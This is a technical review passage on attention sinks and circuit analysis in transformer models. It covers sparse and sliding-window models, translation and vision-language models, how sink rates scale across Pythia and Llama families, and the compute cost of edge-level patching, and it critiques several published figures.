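The sparse models are much easier to analyse. On a copying task, Draye and colleagues needed 9 heads to account for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across their tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention links. For each model, they used either zero or mean ablation, depending on which produced the smaller circuit, so the sparse and original models weren't always ablated the same way.

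A circuit from the sparse model doesn't necessarily describe the original. On two GPT-2 tasks, only about 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same in both models. The overlap in attention links was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. Fine-tuning had removed unused links but also reorganised the computation. Path patching in the sparse model can suggest important edges, which then need to be tested in the original.

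### Layers that cannot reach the first token

Some models combine full attention with sliding-window layers. Late in a long text, a head in a sliding-window layer can't attend to the first token. Gu and colleagues found that the earliest token inside the window usually doesn't become a sink in its place, and that very small windows prevent the sink from forming. Peng and colleagues cite similar results for models that alternate the two types of layer, where only the full-attention layers have a first-position sink.

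The learned term in gpt-oss is useful here because it is available at every position, even in the half of the layers that have a window of 128 tokens. For other models with sliding windows, an experimenter should measure sinks separately in each type of layer. If a test prompt is short enough to fit inside the window, every head can reach the first token, and the results won't apply to longer texts.

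### Translation and diffusion models

Translation models often have an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. The decoder uses cross-attention to read the encoder's output. In *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Mutisya and Mugane (2026) measured cross-attention in the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. They used 1,000 English sentences translated into Swahili, Kikuyu, Somali and Luo.

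Between 78% and 87% of cross-attention went to the token that marks the end of the source sentence, and ordinary words received 9% to 17%. The paper reports that the tags identifying each language received about 2% in its main results, but 40% to 45% in a later section. The higher figure can't be right if the end token alone receives 78% or more.

Unlike a first-token sink, the end token can read the entire source sentence, because attention in the encoder runs in both directions. Its state can therefore differ between two prompts, and patching it can have an effect. Mutisya and Mugane propose that the decoder attends there when it needs nothing from the source, but they base this on attention weights and didn't ablate the token. The end token could also carry a summary of the sentence. Replacing its value vector with the one from another source sentence would test this.

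Some researchers recommend removing sink tokens from attention maps and rescaling the remaining weights. This makes word alignments easier to see, but it also hides how much of the head's weight was on the sink. After rescaling, a row with 1% of its weight on words can look the same as one with 100%.

In vision transformers, sinks tend to fall on background patches with little information, as Su and colleagues note. Diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several passes, usually let every token attend to every other, so the hidden state at any position can depend on the whole text and change from one pass to the next. Patching the first position can therefore have an effect even when both prompts start with the same token, and the experimenter has to specify the pass as well as the position.

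### Vision-language models

A vision-language model converts an image into tokens and feeds them to a language model together with the text. The language model still has its usual sink at a text token, but some image tokens can also attract heavy attention regardless of the question. This misleads anyone who uses the attention map to see which parts of the image the model uses.

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, examined ten vision-language models. They counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 100 times its uniform share of the attention to the image and lay outside the object the question asked about. In seven of the models, sinks received from about a quarter to four-fifths of the attention to the image in the layer where their share was largest. In the other three, they received at most 15%.

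The underlying language model largely determines whether visual sinks appear. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same vision encoder, but visual sinks held 2% of the image attention in InternVL3-8B, which is built on Qwen2.5, and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, which is built on Qwen3. Other factors also matter, since two smaller models built on Qwen3 fell below the 15% threshold.

Zhang and colleagues found that visual sinks have keys pointing in the same direction as the text sink's key $k_*$. With $\bar k$ for the average key of all image tokens, they measured

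$$\frac{(k_j - \bar k)\cdot(k_* - \bar k)}{\lVert k_j - \bar k\rVert\,\lVert k_* - \bar k\rVert}$$

This measure separated sinks from other image tokens almost perfectly in all seven models. The length of the hidden state, a common sign of massive activations, worked in only some model families.

They also tested the direction's causal role on 20 images, in the four of these seven models that use full attention throughout. Removing the direction from the sinks' keys eliminated their excess attention, while removing a random direction had no effect. Giving eight random image tokens the text sink's key raised their combined share of the image attention to 91–97%.

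In a larger test, the freed attention went mostly to the text sink, whose share of the question's attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points. Accuracy changed by at most three points, and next-token probabilities changed very little. This is a better way to remove a sink than blocking it, because a second sink absorbs the freed weight before it can reach content tokens. In InternVL3.5-8B, the most-attended image token in the corrected map fell on the queried object in 72% of cases, up from none.

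The other three models with visual sinks, Google's Gemma-4 models, behave differently. Most of their layers use sliding windows, and the image can push the text sink outside the window available to the question tokens. A few image tokens then take most of the image attention in those layers. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image until the whole prompt fitted inside the window, between a third and half of the question's attention moved back to the text.

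The value vectors of these image tokens are ordinary in size, so the heads that attend to them write a substantial output. Changing the sinks' keys in Gemma-4-12B also changed the next-token probabilities far more than it did in the full-attention models, with a KL divergence of 0.531 compared with 0.004 or less. An experimenter who classified these heads as idle because they attend to sinks would discard edges that the model uses.

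## How sinks and circuits change with model size

Researchers have found attention sinks in models from 14 million to 405 billion parameters. It is less clear whether sinks get stronger as models grow, because the published measurements use different model families, texts and thresholds.

### Sink rates by family

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu and colleagues compared models of different sizes in the GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Even Pythia-14M had a sink. Larger models tended to have clearly higher sink rates only in the Pythia family. In Llama 2, the rate was 92.47% at 7 billion parameters and 91.69% at 13 billion. Rates this high have little room to rise, so attention to the sink may still grow with model size even when the rate stays flat. In BLOOM, the share of collapsed heads that Schallon measured fell with size.

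Barbero and colleagues used a much stricter threshold, counting a head as a sink head if it gave the BOS token more than 80% of its attention on average. They measured three Llama 3.1 models on 170 prompts. The last column below is calculated from the others.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Sink rate | Heads per layer below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 45.97% | 17 |
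| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 64 | 73.49% | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 128 | 78.29% | 28 |

They describe the 8B model as significantly more active than the larger ones. It has a larger share of active heads, but not a larger number. The 70B model has twice as many heads per layer as the 8B model, and about the same number per layer fall below the threshold. The total number below the threshold rises from about 550 in the 8B model to 3,500 in the 405B model, so a circuit search in the larger model has more candidates. In all three models, strong sinks were least common in the middle layers.

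The paper's introduction says that almost 80% of the attention in the 405B model goes to BOS, but the table reports a share of heads. If 78.29% of heads each give BOS more than 80% of their attention, the average over all heads could be as low as 63%.

These results can't be compared directly with those of Gu and colleagues, who measured 99.02% in Llama-3-8B. Comparing that figure with the 78.29% for the 405B model would suggest that sinks weaken with size, but the Llama 3.1 results show that they strengthen. The sink rate depends on the threshold used. Suppose every head in a small model gives the first token 70% of its attention, and every head in a large model gives it 85%. At a threshold of 0.3, both models have a sink rate of 100%. At 0.8, the rate is 0% for the small model and 100% for the large one.

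Other studies of Pythia models use different definitions. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) calls a head a first-token head if it attends to the first token more than to any other, and gives it at least 30 times the attention it would get if the head attended uniformly.

| Study | Attention required on the first position | Text | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 30% | 64 tokens | All |
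| Barbero and colleagues | 80% | 170 prompts | All |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | 30%, usually with a clear lead over other patterns | 22-token copying prompts | Last position |
| Xu | About 12% | 256 tokens | The position that makes the prediction |

At least 70% of Pythia-410M's heads count as first-token heads under Xu's definition, compared with 63% under the rules of Bayat Makou and colleagues. To compare model sizes across families, researchers would need to run every model on the same texts, cut to the same number of tokens, and report the full distribution of BOS mass so that readers could apply any threshold.

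### Depth, training length and context length

Larger models usually have more layers, more heads and wider hidden states, and they often train on more text. The Llama 3.1 comparison therefore can't show which of these strengthens the sink. Barbero and colleagues derived a bound on mixing that predicts stronger sinks in deeper models, but testing this properly would require models that differ only in depth.

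The Pythia models come closer to separating depth from parameter count. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B both have 24 layers of 16 heads, but the larger model's hidden states are twice as wide. Bayat Makou and colleagues label 63% of heads in Pythia-410M and 67% in Pythia-1.4B as BOS-sink heads. Pythia-1B has more parameters than Pythia-410M but only 16 layers of 8 heads, and its share is lower, at 56%. The share follows the number of layers and heads more closely than the number of parameters. Layers and heads mostly increase together across the family, so comparing these models can't separate the two.

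Deeper models can also have higher sink rates simply because early layers without sinks make up a smaller share of the model. Xu found no first-token heads in the first two layers of any model at any training checkpoint. If those layers never have sinks, the highest possible rate is 67% in a 6-layer model and 92% in a 24-layer model. This effect can't explain the Llama 3.1 results, because the limit would rise only from 94% in the 8B model to 98% in the 405B model. It also depends on how sink heads are defined, since under Bayat Makou and colleagues' rules, BOS-sink heads were the most common type in the first two layers of Pythia-70M.

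Context length is easier to isolate. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on sequences of 128, 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. They trained every model on 5 billion tokens, with the same number of tokens per step. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and much more common at the longer lengths. Lack of exposure to the first position can't explain this, because each sequence has one first position, and the 128-token model trained on about 39 million sequences while the 2,048-token model trained on only 2.4 million.

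The models reached similar validation losses. Barbero and colleagues take this as a sign that sinks may be a necessary side effect of training capable models on long contexts. The result fits that view, but it also shows that a model trained on short sequences can reach a similar loss with almost no sink.

Training length also affects sinks. In the 60-million-parameter models of Gu and colleagues, sinks appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, or after roughly 1 to 2 billion tokens, and then grew stronger. The 120-million-parameter models of Barbero and colleagues had sink rates of at most about 40% after 5 billion tokens, while a similar model trained on 30 billion tokens reached 65%. The two experiments may have used different test texts, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

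Optimiser settings can affect sinks as much as model size does. Weight decay shrinks a model's weights slightly at each training step. When Gu and colleagues increased it from 0.1 to 0.5 in their 60-million-parameter model, the sink rate rose from 18.18% to 41.08%, close to the 45.11% they measured in a 1-billion-parameter model. The loss also rose, from 3.73 to 3.80. At a weight decay of 5.0 the sink disappeared, but the loss was 5.24, so that model had barely learned to predict text. Lower learning rates delayed and weakened the sink, even with additional training steps, and models trained on too little data overfitted and formed no sink. Comparisons between model sizes are therefore hard to interpret unless the models share a training recipe.

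### Whether the same circuit recurs

A circuit's algorithm can stay the same during training and across model sizes while the heads that carry it out change. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this finding to Tigges and colleagues (2024), who followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of Pythia training and across models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. One circuit performed the name task, and another produced the next item in a sequence. Tigges and colleagues compared heads, not individual edges, so a stable algorithm could still run over different connections.

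Even models with the same architecture and size can use different heads for the same task. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times, changing only the random seed. Each model learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text, but each used a different set of heads. In one model, disabling four first-layer heads lowered accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while disabling four others in the same layer had no effect. A head's layer and number therefore reveal little about its role in another model, so researchers have to match heads by what they do.

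Franco and colleagues found that different sentence templates for the name task produced systematically different circuits within each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. A comparison of two model sizes should therefore use the same templates, or a difference caused by the prompts may be mistaken for an effect of size.

Circuits can also form before sinks do. In three models with about 1 billion active parameters each, Xu found that induction and previous-token heads appeared within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training, and first-token heads appeared later. Xu dated each head's appearance by its attention pattern, which doesn't prove that the head already affected predictions. Patching the same edge in checkpoints from before and after the sink forms would show how much the edge's score changes, although the rest of the model also changes between checkpoints.

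### Copying circuits from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters

Bayat Makou and colleagues provide the most detailed edge-level comparison by size. The table breaks down their copying circuits by model, with approximate averages in the third column. The "core" contains only edges that appear in the circuits for all five word-frequency conditions.

| Model | Edges in the model | Edges in the circuit | Accuracy, full circuit | Accuracy, core alone | Gap |
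|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 410 (31%) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 1,410 (12%) | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 3,550 (4%) | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 910 (9%) | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2,260 (3%) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.76 |

An unstable search would produce this growing gap even if larger models did not use increasingly different mechanisms for rare and common words. Suppose ACDC keeps a useful edge in 90% of extractions from a small model but only 70% from a large one, because the large model has more substitutes for that edge. If the extractions are independent, the edge has a 59% chance of appearing in all five extractions from the small model and a 17% chance for the large one. Its chance of appearing in at least three of the five is 99% for the small model and 84% for the large one.

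The measurements fit this explanation. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the extraction with new prompts from the same condition, 68% to 73% of the edges in Pythia-70M appeared all three times, compared with 21% to 27% in Pythia-1.4B. This instability would also explain why the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions are nearly sufficient. Requiring an edge to appear in every condition therefore finds the important edges less reliably as models grow.

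Pythia-70M is a poor starting point for a trend because the full model got only 30% to 67% of the prompts right, depending on the condition. The other four models scored at least 92.9%. Their gaps still increase from 0.30 to 0.76, but the effects of size, depth and redundancy can't be separated with only four models.

The circuits also transfer less well in one direction. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits extracted from rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits extracted from more common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rarer words being larger and including most of the edges in the circuits for more common words.

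Circuit size depends on the task as well as the model. In a second task, the models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The curtains near the scaffold", where the noun nearer the verb differs in number from the subject. The average circuit grew from 30 edges in Pythia-70M to 386 in Pythia-1.4B. Pythia-1B's circuit had 151 edges, slightly more than Pythia-410M's 133, whereas its copying circuit was about a quarter the size of Pythia-410M's. In four of the five models, the difference in transfer between rare and common words was the opposite of that for copying.

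The types of heads change with size too. These counts use the labels of Bayat Makou and colleagues.

| Model | All heads | BOS-sink | Previous-token | Induction | No dominant pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 48 | 17 (35%) | 11 | 3 | 17 |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 82 (57%) | 20 | 5 | 37 |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 241 (63%) | 24 | 8 | 111 |
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 72 (56%) | 11 | 4 | 41 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 258 (67%) | 17 | 7 | 102 |

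The share of previous-token heads falls from 23% in the smallest model to 4% in the largest, but their number stays between 11 and 24. The share falls because larger models add many other heads, most of which attend mainly to BOS at the position where the model makes its prediction. The values in the induction column are too low because of the labelling problem described earlier. If heads are classified by their attention to the answer, Pythia-1.4B has 25 induction heads, all of which belong to the shared core.

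Xu reports that a constant 17% to 19% of heads do identifiable specialised work across a range of model sizes. In the more detailed results, the share is about 18% in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M but varies from 4.7% to 27.3% in the three larger models. Xu therefore restricts the claim to models of similar scale within one family.

### Previous-token heads in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE

If models in general rely on the standard induction circuit, disabling their previous-token heads should impair induction in all of them. Xu's procedure tests this in Pythia 1B and two models from the Allen Institute for AI, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through 8 of the 64 MLPs in a layer, so it uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. The three models use similar numbers of parameters per token, so the test compares architectures and training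 data more than scale.

The procedure selects previous-token heads that give the preceding token at least 100 times the attention a uniform head would. It zeroes the selected heads before the output projection, which avoids the coding error Huang found. One control disables the same number of random heads in the same layers, and another disables every head in those layers. Xu considers one random draw adequate when the control's effect is small, although several draws would show how much that effect varies.

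Accuracy on Xu's induction test leaves very little room to measure a drop. The test uses 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, most of which are filler, and the model has to predict a random token B after the second occurrence of A.

| Model | Accuracy before ablation | Right answers out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 81 |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 20 |
| OLMoE | 4.80% | 96 |

These scores are well above chance, since a random guess among the 9,900 possible tokens would be right about 0.01% of the time. But even a complete loss of induction in OLMo 1B would lower accuracy by one percentage point. If disabling the previous-token heads cut the number of right answers from 20 to 12, the 40% relative decline would come from only eight sequences.

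The same problem affects Xu's results for induction heads. Xu concludes that a small group of these heads is necessary in every model, and that the heads selected by a standard threshold account for 94% of the full effect in Pythia 1B, 95% in OLMo 1B and 100% in OLMoE. If the full effect in OLMo 1B is losing all 20 correct answers, the difference between 95% and 100% is one sequence. Xu also records how often the correct token is among the model's top five, and its average logit. The logit is better for comparison here because it can fall on every sequence, including those the model already gets wrong.

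If induction dropped clearly after previous-token heads were disabled, that would show that it depends on them in some way. Path patching would still be needed to show that these heads feed into the induction heads' keys. If disabling them had no effect, the baseline might already have been low, or other heads below the selection threshold might do the same job.

### The cost of testing every edge

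The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of heads. In Pythia, the heads and the MLP of a layer work in parallel and don't read each other's output. With $H$ heads per layer, $L$ layers and $n = H + 1$ components per layer, the number of edges is

$$E = \frac{n^2 L(L-1)}{2} + 2nL + 1$$

The first term counts connections between components in different layers, and the rest count connections between components and the embedding or final output. The formula reproduces all five edge counts that Bayat Makou and colleagues report. It doesn't depend on hidden-state width, which is why Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have the same number of edges.

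Each exact test also requires more computation in a model with more parameters, commonly estimated at two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The figures in the table use this estimate for 100 prompts of 22 tokens each, on a processor assumed to perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. In each Llama layer, the heads run before the MLP, so the edge count for Llama 3.1 405B also includes connections from each head to the MLP in its own layer.

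| | Pythia-1.4B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 80,581 | 131 million |
| Operations to test one edge | 6.2 × 10¹² | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Operations to test every edge | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ | 2.3 × 10²³ |
| Time on one processor | 21 minutes | 18.5 years |

The Llama model has about 290 times as many parameters and 1,600 times as many edges, so testing every edge takes about 470,000 times as much compute. Treating queries, keys and values as separate inputs would roughly triple the number of edges in both models.

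Actual searches take much longer than this ideal case. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours to extract their 75 circuits, or almost 10 per circuit, even though most of the models were smaller than 1.4 billion parameters. Memory limits also kept them from removing BOS-sink edges in Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, so they couldn't test whether those edges continue to matter less as models grow.

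The cost of attribution patching grows with the size of the model but not with the number of edges, which is why edge-level evidence on large models relies more on gradient estimates. Besides the errors that saturated attention causes, the estimates can become less useful as the graph grows. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC with averaged gradients on the copying task:

| Model | Accuracy, ACDC circuit | Accuracy, gradient circuit with as many edges | Edges the gradient circuit needs for half the model's accuracy |
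|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 42% | 24% | 1.5 times as many |
| Pythia-160M | 92% | 15% | 2 times |
| Pythia-410M | 96% | 9% | 3 times |
| Pythia-1B | 93% | 6% | 3 times |
| Pythia-1.4B | 88% | 2% | 5 times |

One reason may be that the gradient method ranks each edge separately, so the highest-ranked edges don't necessarily form complete paths from input to output. The result may not apply to other tasks, since averaged gradients did well on the name task in the benchmark that Brunello and colleagues cite.

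Researchers have run exact tests of selected connections in larger models than they have used for searches over every edge. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched the complete graph of a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Andersen and colleagues ran automated path patching between attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B, and Ye and colleagues patched chosen paths in Gemma-2 9B. Kramár and colleagues made exact measurements in Pythia-12B, but of whole components, not edges. Other groups may have tested larger models, so 1.4 billion parameters for a complete search and 9 billion for selected paths are lower bounds.
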